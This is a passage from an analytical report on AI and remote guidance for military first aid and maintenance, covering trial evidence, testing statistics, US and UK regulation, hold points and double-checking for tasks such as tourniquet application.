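Walter, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Telemedicine in Disaster Medicine*, provide a rare comparison of remote medical advice with a printed card. They studied seven treatment tents during a mass-casualty exercise in Hamburg in March 2024, with 151 simulated patients. Every tent had a pocket card of the German disaster guidelines. One also had a doctor. In four others, a responder with about three months' training wore a camera and took advice from a remote doctor or an experienced paramedic. The remaining two had only the card and responders with basic training.

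| Help available | Needed treatments ordered or given | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Card only | 3 of 40 (8 per cent) | 3 to 20 per cent |
| Card and remote paramedic | 23 of 45 (51 per cent) | 37 to 65 per cent |
| Card and remote doctor | 28 of 49 (57 per cent) | 43 to 70 per cent |
| Card and doctor in the tent | 22 of 39 (56 per cent) | 41 to 71 per cent |

This gap is too big to dismiss, but it exaggerates the effect of the advice. Only the tents with remote advisers could call on a mobile emergency doctor. Some of the treatments, including pain relief, would normally involve a doctor, so responders with only a card may have known what the patient needed but lacked the authority to give it. The researchers randomly assigned tents to groups but not patients to tents, and with only seven tents, one good or bad team could shift a group's result. The confidence intervals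 do not account for this.

Bad connections also delayed treatment orders in the exercise. With a remote paramedic, the median wait for the first order was 19.3 minutes as a casualty would experience it, or 8.6 minutes after the researchers subtracted the time when the link was down.

One remedy is to store the coming steps on the device. The review *Augmented Reality in Real-time Telemedicine and Telementoring* describes an experiment by Andersen and colleagues on guiding people over a limited network as they cut an emergency airway. Those who could play stored videos of future steps spent less time idle and scored higher than those with ordinary remote mentoring. They also had a different display, which may explain part of the difference.

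These trials show what good guidance can achieve through equipment that an AI assistant might also use, but not that an AI could provide that guidance. The surgeons advising the corpsmen recognised mistakes they had not been told to expect and explained them in a few words. An assistant built on the EgoMAGIC models, which missed most tourniquet steps, would have had much less information on which to base a correction.

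### Mechanics and pilots

For mechanics, the military evidence is mostly demonstrations and claims. In March 2024, US Marines at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, began experimenting with headsets that let a distant technician see what a Marine sees and talk the Marine through a repair. *Marines test mixed reality 'telemaintenance' for battlefield repairs* (South, 2024) quotes Brigadier General Michael McWilliams calling the potential impacts "tremendous", but gives no repair times, error counts or numbers of machines returned to service. South also reports that the US Army has helped Ukrainian mechanics remotely and that the Navy began testing the idea on aircraft carriers in 2020.

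Without remote help, Marines often have to ship broken equipment back to a depot, which may be impossible in a war across the Pacific. Remote help could therefore be useful even if each repair took longer than it would with an expert present. But someone would still need to show that the repairs were correct.

The evidence on AI guidance for mechanics has a similar gap. Huff describes a prototype called COACH, from the company RedShred, that guides a user through work on a small Honda engine. It tells the user to remove the nut on the air-filter cover and then the cover, and can show a 3D model of the engine that the user turns with hand gestures. The prototype shows that software can present the steps, but neither it nor NeoLens's own figures show that mechanics make fewer mistakes with AI guidance.

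A fairly inexpensive trial could settle this. Researchers would plant the same faults in several engines, give half the mechanics the assistant and half the ordinary manual, and count the faults found, the good parts replaced and the engines that still ran an hour later. If they measured only time, a mechanic who quickly fitted the wrong part would score well.

In the AdaptiveCoPilot experiment, pilots made more errors with the AI-adapted guidance than with the checklist. Only eight pilots took part, so the result does not prove that such systems generally make pilots worse, but it is a reason to test them carefully.

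### Written advice and manual skill

The largest of these trials tested AI-generated advice in a laboratory rather than an emergency. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants worked without human guidance on five biology tasks over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

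The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of 77 people with language models completed it (5.2 per cent), against five of 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

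Results on single tasks were more favourable. Growing cells requires careful handling and a clean technique, and 68.8 per cent of people with the models succeeded at it, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without (p = 0.059). People with the models succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Across the longer tasks, they tended to get further through the procedure even when they did not finish. The advice seems to have helped people get started more than it helped them reach a correct result. For example, in a task where the models often gave wrong details, people who used them requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

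Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This makes sense for manual work, because a video shows how to hold a tool and what a good result looks like, while text has to describe them. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture, so the models had only their typed messages to work from. Those messages would leave out any problem that a novice didn't recognise.

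The trial used mid-2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. Newer models may give more accurate advice, and a model with a camera feed would not depend on the novice to notice a problem. The results are better evidence of how hard it is to turn written advice into skilled handwork than of what current systems can do.

### Faster, surer and better are different results

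The trials give different answers depending on which outcome one looks at.

| Guidance | Compared with | Quality of work | Speed | Users' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten steps in a headset | Video just before the task | Same or worse | Slower | EMTs neutral, paramedics preferred the video |
| Specialist through a headset, leg surgery | No help | Better | Slower | Very satisfied |
| Surgeon's view and drawings, airway surgery | Surgeon's voice alone | Better | Same | Felt faster, some frustration |
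| Specialist by phone, video or glasses, newborns | No help | Better | Not compared | Helpful, especially to the least trained |
| Language model, laboratory work | Internet alone | No clear difference in the main outcome | Faster on one task | Belief in its helpfulness fell over time |

Guidance often slows people down because they have to listen, read and check, and because they do steps they would otherwise have skipped. The medics who operated alone finished sooner in part because they had not fully opened two compartments. The review *The Role of Augmented Reality in Surgical Training* reports that the corpsmen's mentoring system also reduced placement errors in a basic surgical exercise, but that placing the ports (the openings for instruments) took 19 per cent longer.

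A slower attempt can still produce a working result sooner. If the user notices each failure at once and starts again with the same chance of success,

average time to a working result = time per attempt / chance that an attempt works

Suppose a soldier working alone takes 60 seconds to apply a tourniquet and succeeds half the time. If the soldier retries after each failure, getting a working tourniquet on takes 120 seconds on average. Guidance that raises the time per attempt to 90 seconds and the chance of success to 90 per cent cuts that average to 100 seconds. If the soldier does not notice a failure and so does not retry, working without guidance leaves more casualties bleeding. Delay does more harm in some procedures than in others. If guidance makes an EMT take an extra minute and a half to start ventilating a patient who has stopped breathing, the delay may do more harm than the guidance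 prevents.

Users' confidence can rise even when neither their speed nor their accuracy improves. They have a calm voice or a clear display to follow, and often cannot see the mistakes an examiner would mark. On average, the headset did not save the corpsmen time, though they believed it did. Confidence can also fall with experience. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, people with language models came to think the models helped them less, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing something useful. Armed forces that test an assistant for one afternoon and then hand out a questionnaire may measure only first impressions.

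### What nobody in these trials faced

The medical trials used simulated patients, manikins that do not struggle, or embalmed legs that do not bleed. Rojas-Muñoz and colleagues added smoke and gunfire, which made the headset lose track of its position several times, but the corpsmen were in no danger. The researchers warn that bright sunlight makes the drawings look dim and can overheat the device.

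The trials also do not show how guidance works for someone who has not slept. The Hamburg exercise lasted seven and a half hours, much less than the day or more that a soldier in Ukraine may spend with a casualty. *Advancing Special Operations Combat Medic Training and Performance in Exceptionally Austere Environments*, by Nevins, Rund and colleagues, describes an exercise in harsher conditions. Special operations medics practised surgery and anaesthesia on a moving train in the Arctic while remote doctors advised them through AR glasses and sensors recorded their sleep and stress. Nevins and colleagues write that the advice enhanced performance, but they had no comparison group and give no performance scores, so this was a demonstration.

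The mentors in these trials were also experts trying to give correct advice. The researchers never had them give wrong advice on purpose, so the trials don't show how often medics would follow it during surgery. The researchers also didn't test whether soldiers whose only first-aid lesson was months earlier do better with an assistant that watches them work or with a printed tourniquet card.

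## Checks before a system is used

Before an army issues an assistant, it needs evidence about the assistant's instructions, its software and the people who will follow its instructions. No single test covers all three, so testers should run several, starting with the cheapest. If a test reveals a serious failure, they should return the assistant to its developers before anyone pays for the next test.

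### Six tests and what each can miss

Experts first compare every instruction the assistant can give with the current manual or guideline and check that it has kept its conditions and warnings. Someone then carries out the steps on a manikin or a machine, using only that text. These tests would catch a tourniquet procedure that omits the pulse check, but they cannot show whether the software will choose the right instruction for the wound or whether a frightened soldier will understand it. Experts can check every instruction only if the list is fixed, as with a tourniquet procedure of eight steps. A chatbot composes a new answer to every question, so they can approve only its sources and a sample of its answers.

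Next, testers run the software on recorded questions, videos and scans with known answers. This reveals unrecognised steps, confused equipment variants and arteries labelled as veins, and testers can repeat it thousands of times. The cases must be new to the software. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI under realistic conditions, calls for an independent test set that shares no item with the training data and that developers never receive. The test set must resemble real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include unfamiliar examples. Two video frames taken a second apart still count as different items, so testers should also keep the same people and places from appearing in both the training and test data.

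A test on recorded video cannot show how a soldier would respond to the assistant's guidance. If the assistant says to tighten the band, the soldier in the video carries on as before. A good score may therefore be weak evidence that the assistant works in practice. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not reflect its operational performance.

In the third test, people make planned mistakes in front of the camera. They put the tourniquet band below the wound, lock the rod without twisting it, or skip the pulse check, and testers count the errors the assistant misses. Testers also need many correct runs to measure how often it gives false warnings. A flow sensor inside the manikin should determine whether the tourniquet works, because an observer, like the camera, can misjudge a loose band. The test doesn't measure how often real users make each mistake,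 and it leaves out any mistake the testers didn't think of.

In the fourth test, a controller plants errors in the guidance, such as a wrong instruction or silence about a loose band, and testers record how many users notice. This measures overreliance, which the earlier tests can't detect, but it doesn't measure how often the assistant makes errors on its own. Testers have to combine this result with the error rate from recorded cases. If the assistant gives wrong guidance on 1 per cent of steps in those cases, and users follow 80 per cent of planted errors, users will follow wrong guidance on about 0.8 per cent of steps. The true figure may be higher because users are more careful when they suspect planted errors, so testers should plant few errors among many correct instructions.

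Only a trial with the intended users shows whether they do better with the assistant. For the tourniquet, the trial would randomly assign soldiers whose first-aid lesson was months ago to use the assistant, a printed card or no help. If half succeed with the card and 70 per cent with the assistant, the trial needs roughly 90 soldiers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The headset trial with EMTs and paramedics had 15 per group. Even 90 is far too few to find an instruction that is dangerous one time in a thousand.

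Finally, testers try the assistant in the field, where they smear the camera with mud, cut the connection and let the battery run down halfway through a procedure. The assistant should tell the soldier which check it can no longer make, and the soldier should be able to finish the procedure without the assistant. A dangerous design would leave "bleeding stopped" on the display after the camera's view of the wound was blocked. Field trials use simulated injuries and cover few cases because they are expensive.

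### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer in a share p of cases. The chance that n independent cases contain no dangerous answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases with no dangerous answer | 95 per cent upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19 per cent |
| 200 | 1.5 per cent |
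| 299 | 1 per cent |
| About 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |

A chatbot that gave dangerous answers 19 per cent of the time would give none in about one out of twenty 14-question tests. Field Care GPT's pilot was that size, though the chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers may be far lower. When a test of n cases finds no dangerous answers, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by n, so making that limit ten times lower takes ten times as many cases.

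The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and they are easy to overcount. Six referees reviewed Field Care GPT's 14 answers, but their reviews do not count as 84 cases. Likewise, 200 prompts that word 20 situations in ten ways each may be worth little more than 20 cases, for which the bound is 14 per cent. Repeating a question is useful because a language model may answer differently each time, but it does not test new situations.

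The cases must also represent what soldiers will ask. A doctor writing questions in an office will name the injury correctly, while a soldier may type "leg bad, won't stop". Reviewers must also be able to recognise a dangerous answer. If they miss one in five, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers, after 200 cases in which they found none, rises from 1.5 to about 1.9 per cent.

If testers find one dangerous answer in 200, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers rises from 1.5 to about 2.35 per cent. Correcting that answer does not lower the bound again, because the developers have fixed only the case they know about. To return to 1.5 per cent, they need to test the system on 200 new cases and find no dangerous answers.

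### Weighing errors by harm

An average harm score can obscure a fatal instruction. For example, two hypothetical chatbots each answer 1,000 questions, and the scoring gives clumsy wording a harm weight of 1 and an instruction that would kill a weight of 1,000.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 950 | 990 |
| Clumsy answers | 50 | 8 |
| Fatal answers | 0 | 2 |
| Average acceptability | 95 per cent | 99 per cent |
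| Total harm | 50 | 2,008 |

B has the better average but does about 40 times as much harm. A test of 200 randomly chosen questions would have a two-in-three chance of finding neither type of fatal answer, so the testers would probably recommend B.

Testers could do better by concentrating on situations in which a wrong answer can kill. Suppose B's fatal answers all concern bleeding from the groin, which is too high for an ordinary tourniquet, and that such questions make up 1 per cent of the total. B would then get a fifth of them fatally wrong, and a test of 30 such questions would have a 99.9 per cent chance of exposing the fault. Because this test asks about groin wounds more often than soldiers would, its results cannot simply be averaged with the rest.

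Experts should set the weights before they see any results, or they may choose weights that favour the system they already like. Errors that the user is less likely to notice should also get more weight, so a plausible but wrong bolt setting should count for more than an obvious mistranslation. An F1 score, which DARPA used for PTG's targets, has no such weights, so an unsecured strap counts the same as a missed pulse check.

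Many small improvements can still offset one deadly instruction in a weighted total, so armed forces should set a separate limit for errors that could kill. They should also ask for more than the "90% solution" that Field Care GPT's stakeholders wanted, by specifying what the other 10 per cent may contain.

### Who may change an instruction?

Developers can fix their software, but they have no authority to change the procedure it teaches. In the US Air Force, a technical order is a military order that mechanics must follow. A mechanic who finds a mistake can recommend a change, but the office responsible for the order's technical content must approve it. Members of the Committee on Tactical Combat Casualty Care (CoTCCC) vote on proposed changes to the TCCC guidelines.

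If an assistant rewrites the text of a procedure and drops a condition or swaps two steps, it has in practice changed the procedure without anyone approving the change. An assistant that composes a repair from a parts diagram goes further, and an Air Force mechanic who followed it in place of the technical order would be disobeying an order. It is safest for the people responsible for the procedure to approve the exact words on the display. Where that is impossible, the assistant should show the approved passage beside its own version, at least for steps that could injure someone.

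### When guidance software is a medical device

US law excludes software that supports medical decisions from the definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. Unlike the statutory criteria, this guidance is not legally binding.

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
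2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

AI-GUIDE fails the first criterion because it analyses ultrasound images. A headset that analyses images of a wound probably fails it too, because the FDA counts pictures as medical images if software analyses them for a medical purpose, even if they were taken for another reason.

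A chatbot that only reads text may pass the first two criteria, but whether it passes the third depends on who uses it. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to give care. A medic with a civilian certification would probably qualify, but a soldier with basic first-aid training almost certainly would not. Tran lists quick access for "the average soldier" among Field Care GPT's requirements, and under the FDA's interpretation a chatbot for that user is a device.

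Software for urgent tasks also does not qualify for the exclusion, whoever uses it. The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The agency's January revision removed most of the wording that made urgent software fail the third criterion, according to the National Law Review, but a tourniquet assistant would still fail the fourth.

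The FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias, but the evidence is less clear. In the tumour-cell experiment, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often. The rule is still sensible, because someone with one minute to stop a bleed cannot read the study behind an instruction.

FDA requirements for software that counts as a medical device vary with risk, and the agency chooses not to enforce them for some software. Software in this category is not necessarily unsafe, nor does it necessarily need FDA approval before use. A wrong instruction about brakes can also be fatal, but these rules do not cover repair assistants.

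### What US defence policy requires

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has binding rules for testing AI that is not a weapon. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set the requirements, and guidebooks explain how to meet them. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers operational testing of the systems the department acquires, and Manual 5000.101 adds procedures for AI.

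Several of the manual's requirements suit guidance systems. Testers must evaluate the software together with its user, including whether the user can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also evaluate the consequences of possible errors and the instructions given to users. The manual does not require testers to plant wrong guidance, but it would be hard to measure users' reactions convincingly without doing so.

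The main gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI. The Department of Defense focused it on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and plans to extend it when test procedures for other types mature. If the Army bought AI-GUIDE through its normal acquisition system, the manual would cover the vein detector. It would not cover the language model in Field Care GPT or VictorBot, even though it lists hallucinations among the problems that test plans must consider. The parent instruction does not focus on one type of AI, so generative systems that the department acquires still need operational testing, but the manual's AI test procedures do not apply to them.

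The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers nonbinding guidance on testing during development. Contracts add requirements for language models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, new terms call for models that put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and give suppliers 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output. Officials can adapt the terms to the risk of each purchase. They should shorten the deadline for a chatbot that advises medics on doses, because three weeks is far too long to wait for an answer about a wrong dose.

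A law enacted in December 2025 requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI, with performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also announces that the test office and its partners will overhaul test policy and manuals, so the current versions may be replaced.

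The US government wants both assurance and speed, which may conflict. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June memorandum calls for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear accountability. The memorandum also tells agencies to adopt AI faster. The department's January strategy emphasises rapid experimentation and removes "bureaucratic barriers", according to Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. Quick experiments on manikins are a good idea, but a commander under pressure to field AI may regard a test with 3,000 cases as one of these barriers.

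The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, is a directive on dependable AI across defence, whereas the US manual deals specifically with testing. UK law has no equivalent of the four-part US exclusion for medical software, so whether an assistant counts as a medical device depends mainly on the medical purpose its maker intends for it. NATO's principles of responsible use commit allies to qualities such as reliability and traceability, but do not set out a test procedure.

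### What to retest after a change

A test result applies to the combination of model, documents, sensors and users that was tested. If one of these changes, part of the evidence may no longer hold.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a smaller one for offline use | Any answer or detection can change | All recorded cases and staged mistakes, then a short user trial |
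| New edition of a manual or guideline | Old and new steps mix, or the search finds a different passage | Expert approval of every changed instruction, and recorded questions on related topics |
| New camera or ultrasound probe | Objects look different or fall outside the view | Recorded cases made with the new sensor, staged mistakes and field trials |
| New user group | People ask differently, make other mistakes or trust the system more | Planted wrong guidance and a trial with those users |
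| New setting, such as a front with slow evacuation | Correct advice becomes harmful | Expert approval for that setting, and field trials |

A new model is the most demanding case, because developers can't tell from the outside which answers have changed. Manual 5000.101 notes that retraining the same type of model on the same data can also produce a different model. Suppose the old model gave no dangerous answers in 200 cases and the new one gives none in the same 200. The upper bound on the new model's rate of dangerous answers is 1.5 per cent. Testers cannot combine the results and claim 400 cases, because they tested two different systems.

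A test set also becomes less reliable the more it is used. Developers who learn which cases failed will fix those cases, and after a few rounds the score may improve more than the assistant does. Testers should keep some cases secret and keep adding new ones.

Compression shrinks a model to fit a smaller device, and the change is easy to overlook because the product keeps its name. According to the manual, testers should consider the effects of compression when a model moves between platforms. A software update can also change a product without users noticing, so a supplier should not be able to update a fielded assistant without telling the army that uses it.

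Under binding US policy, programme managers must define in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and test strategies must identify measures to re-evaluate when a system gains new sensors or data. Medical device makers can ask the FDA to authorise specified future changes under a predetermined change control plan. Congress's audit office, GAO, wants defence test policy to go further and require repeated testing with continuing input from users. A full retest after every corrected typing error would be wasteful and might discourage corrections. For a small change to a manual, expert approval and a few dozen recorded questions are probably enough if the model has not changed.

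### When the alternative is no help

The best argument against all this testing is that people are dying now. A soldier alone with a bleeding friend needs only an assistant that leaves the friend better off, even if it is imperfect, and nobody gets help from it during a year of trials. Tran reports that responders at one of the California courses asked for a copy of Field Care GPT, which shows demand for it but not that it helps.

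How many errors are tolerable depends on how badly people perform without the assistant. Suppose 100 casualties each need a tourniquet, and the assistant prevents 40 per cent of the failures that would otherwise occur.

- Novices working alone fail with 50 casualties. The assistant rescues 20 of those attempts, so it does more good than harm unless it spoils more than 20 of the 50 that would have succeeded, or 40 per cent.
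- Medics working alone fail with five. The assistant rescues two, so spoiling more than two of the other 95, or about 2.1 per cent, does net harm.

If each casualty needs one answer from the assistant, a test of 200 cases with no errors is more than enough to rule out net harm with novices and just enough to rule it out with medics. If each casualty needs three answers, the upper bound on the error rate per casualty rises to about 4.4 per cent, and the same test no longer rules out net harm with medics. An army could therefore reasonably give an imperfect assistant to units without a medic but not to medics.

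Comparing an assistant with no help at all is often wrong, because the soldier may have a printed card, a radio or some memory of a lesson. A card costs almost nothing and never needs charging. A trial should compare all the realistic options in the same simulated emergencies. It should include casualties who do not need a tourniquet, because otherwise an assistant that recommends one for every wound, however minor, would score well. Testers should weight the outcomes by harm, counting lost limbs as well as deaths.

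The Pentagon is looking for tools that could support part of this comparison. Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes a planned test system that would assess whether people and AI together achieve better outcomes than either alone. For task guidance, the useful comparison is with a person working alone or with a card, because the software can't do the physical task itself.

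The alternative to the assistant can also change after fielding. If commanders send fewer medics or cut first-aid lessons because soldiers have the assistant, some casualties will get the assistant instead of a medic, and a trial that compared the assistant with no help will not have shown that this is safe. To reduce the risk, the army could limit the release to a few tasks and to units that have no medic, and continue it past a set date only if the results support doing so. It should also keep the number of medics and the training unchanged during that time so that it can tell what the assistant contributed.

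## Checks during use and responsibility for the outcome

Testing before release shows how often an assistant is wrong, but a soldier treating a bleeding comrade needs to know whether its current instructions are correct. The best way to find out is to examine the casualty or, in mechanical work, the machine at set points in the procedure. Some of these should be hold points, where work must stop until the user has completed a stated check.

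### A tourniquet with hold points

Stops delay the task, so designers have to choose carefully where to put them. Applying a tourniquet is urgent and does little lasting harm for about two hours, so the checks beforehand should take a few seconds. The strictest hold point should come before anyone loosens the tourniquet, because loosening it is rarely urgent and can restart a fatal bleed.

| Moment | What the soldier checks | If the check fails |
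|---|---|---|
| Before the first instruction | Who the casualty is and where the blood is coming from | Keep looking, or under fire place the band high on the limb |
| Before applying the band | Whether the wound is on a limb, and whether anyone is shooting | Switch to the instructions for that wound or situation |
| After locking the rod | No bleeding and, unless the limb is an amputation, no pulse beyond the band | Tighten the band or add a second one |
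| Before swapping it for a dressing | Less than two hours since it first went on, no shock, no amputation, and someone free to watch the wound | Leave it on and ask for medical help |
| After every move, and before two hours have passed | Bleeding, pulse and time again | Tighten, or ask for help |

Confirming the casualty matters because a headset that has just timed one person's tourniquet could carry that time over to the next person.

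The instruction must also have only one meaning. Koch and colleagues recommend dropping the word "replacement" from US tourniquet training because it confuses people. "Replace the tourniquet" could mean moving it closer to the wound, which they call repositioning, or swapping it for a dressing, which they call conversion. The Australian Army's one-page guide *Fundamental Tourniquet De-escalation* (2025) still has a "conversion-replacement drill", so an assistant drawing on both documents could mix the terms.

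Repositioning a tourniquet shows how hard it can be to place a hold point. Suppose the soldier put the first tourniquet high on the leg, over the uniform, while under fire. Once they reach cover, CoTCCC recommends putting a second one on bare skin 2 to 3 inches above the bleeding before loosening the first. But the first tourniquet stops the bleeding by itself while it is tight, so a dry wound does not show that the second one works. The soldier should confirm that the second is tight and locked, then loosen the first slowly, keeping a hand on its rod and watching the wound.

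The hardest check before a conversion is for shock. Koch and colleagues list signs that ordinary soldiers already learn, such as rapid breathing, altered focus, and pale or clammy skin. The Australian Army instead requires a pulse at the wrist of no more than 100 beats a minute, or 25 in 15 seconds. Counting is easier than judging whether someone looks unwell, but fear or pain can push a pulse above 100, and a casualty who has lost blood may still be below it. Using both checks is probably better than using either alone.

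### Asking the same AI whether it worked

The soldier could skip the pulse check and ask the headset, "Is it tight?" But the reply would come from the same camera and model that had just guided the work, so asking does not help if the camera cannot measure pressure.

The benefit of a second check depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. If two checks each miss a share m of loose tourniquets, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

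chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two checks each miss 40 per cent of loose tourniquets. If their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both checks miss 16 per cent. If they always fail together (ρ = 1), both miss 40 per cent, and the second check adds nothing. If the second check is a different AI model looking at the same video, the correlation might be 0.8, and both would miss about 35 per cent.

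A second soldier who reads "tourniquet secure" on the headset's display is in the same position as the second model, or a worse one. There is still only one observation of the leg. To check independently, the second soldier should feel for the pulse before seeing the display or hearing what the first soldier found.

Asking the AI again can be useful when it has something new to compare. For example, software could compare an instruction with the approved passage and find that the instruction omits the condition about shock. The soldier still has to check the leg, because this comparison covers only the wording.

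Some physical tests are harder to interpret. CoTCCC considers needle decompression of the chest successful if breathing becomes easier, air hisses out, blood oxygen rises to 90 per cent, or a casualty with no vital signs regains consciousness or a pulse at the wrist. It warns that noise can hide the hiss, and that oxygen may take several minutes to rise and may not reach 90 per cent at altitude. An assistant that asked for an oxygen reading after ten seconds could wrongly conclude that the procedure had failed.

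### The second inspector and the second pilot

Aviation has detailed rules for independent checks. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* describes how a second qualified person inspects critical work. Suppose an assistant guides a mechanic refitting the cables to an aircraft's ailerons, the wing surfaces that make it roll. If the mechanic crosses the cables, each one can still be firmly attached and locked, and every step can look right on camera. The inspector can catch the mistake by moving the control to the left and watching whether the left aileron goes up.

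The CAA wants the inspector to check that everything the mechanic disturbed is correctly assembled and locked, and that the system moves freely over its full range and in the right direction. The CAA's *AMC3 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* notes that some work may need a combination of visual inspection, operational checks and functional tests. The inspector should work from the approved manual and the aircraft, and look at the assistant's record only afterwards. The CAA's rules are civil, and the Military Aviation Authority's *CAE 4000 series* (2026) contains a separate set for British military maintenance.

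In a cockpit with two pilots, one typically reads each checklist item aloud while the other checks the aircraft and answers. For "landing gear down", both can look at the gear's indicator lights. If an assistant announces "gear down" and both pilots accept it without looking at the lights, the crew hasn't checked the gear itself. The strictest hold point comes before shutting down an engine that appears to be on fire. The second pilot should confirm which engine it is and look for another sign of fire. This might have stopped the simulator crews who shut down an engine because of a false alert.

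### How well double-checking works

Much of the evidence on double-checking comes from hospitals, because many require two nurses to check risky medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm more than single-checking does. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they separated independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second.

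*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. This 29 per cent reduction amounts to one error avoided in about 1,160 medicines, and the researchers questioned whether it mattered clinically.

Much of the problem is that people often do not carry out the check as intended. In a simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which observed nurses on children's wards, describes the second check as "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff to do it properly, and some saw no point in rechecking a dose that had been right for three shifts. *Nurses'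 Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, warns that a record of a completed check does not show that anyone checked independently.

*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomised simulation trial, provides the most relevant result for soldiers. Independent double-checking helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help nurses early in their careers. It also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 7.8 minutes). Checking a drug label is different from checking a tourniquet, but the result is a reason not to rely on a second novice. Having one novice watch the wound and the other feel for the pulse would probably be better than asking both whether the work looks right.

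### When the assistant should abstain

An assistant should abstain when it lacks adequate grounds for an instruction, but abstaining makes people safer only if they have a better alternative. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. Its developers then make it abstain on the 200 questions where its confidence is lowest, which include 40 of its errors, so 10 wrong answers remain. If users consult a reference card instead and get 10 per cent of the 200 wrong, the total falls from 50 to 30. If they guess and get 30 per cent wrong, it rises to 70. Abstention reduces errors here only if the alternative is wrong less than 20 per cent of the time, which is the assistant's own error rate on those 200 questions.

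The assistant should stop giving instructions for a step when:

- it cannot see what it needs to see, or the image is very different from its training data;
- it cannot tell which casualty or which version of the equipment it is dealing with;
- no approved passage covers the question, or two current passages conflict;
- the step is one that this user may not perform;
- the user's physical check contradicts the camera.

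Even closely related documents can conflict. For a tourniquet that has been on for two to six hours, Koch and colleagues would let medics consider conversion when they have continuous monitoring, resuscitation equipment and laboratory support. CoTCCC's guidelines mention a laboratory only for tourniquets that have been on longer than six hours. A language model should show the medic both passages and refer them to a doctor rather than settle the difference by itself.

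A refusal with no further guidance would be dangerous during a heavy bleed, so the display should show what the assistant cannot determine and what to do meanwhile, such as "Can't see the wound. Press on it and use your card." The soldier should follow the card for the urgent steps whenever the screen freezes, the battery dies or an instruction contradicts the card.

A mechanic should return to the manual for the same reasons. In the US, the Department of the Air Force's *Aircraft and Equipment Maintenance Management* (2026) requires this, and Air Force Materiel Command (2026) allows only current, verified data for depot repairs. Mechanics should also report any differences they find between the assistant's guidance and the technical order.

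Remote experts are most useful for decisions that a card cannot settle. A soldier should call one if a second tourniquet does not stop the bleeding, if a conversion fails, if the casualty shows signs of shock or if the two-hour limit is close. Koch and colleagues include telemedicine as a point of escalation in their procedure. The expert needs the live picture and the soldier's findings, because an AI-written summary would pass on the assistant's mistakes. The soldier also needs an instruction to follow while waiting, in case nobody answers.

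### Alone and out of contact

A soldier with no connection and no companion can still look at the wound, feel for a pulse, read a card and set a timer. CoTCCC's default for soldiers without medical training is to leave the tourniquet on and keep monitoring the casualty if they have no medical oversight after two hours.

That default protects the casualty's life but puts the limb at risk. The Australian Army labels two to four hours under a tourniquet "unsafe", with reversible harm, four to six hours "critical", with permanent injury, and anything longer "terminal", meaning amputation. So when evacuation takes a day, the soldier's best chance to save the limb is in the first two hours. An offline assistant could help a lot by raising the question after an hour, while the soldier may still act alone. If conversion is not possible, the Australian Army advises moving the tourniquet to 5 centimetres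 above the wound and cooling the limb.

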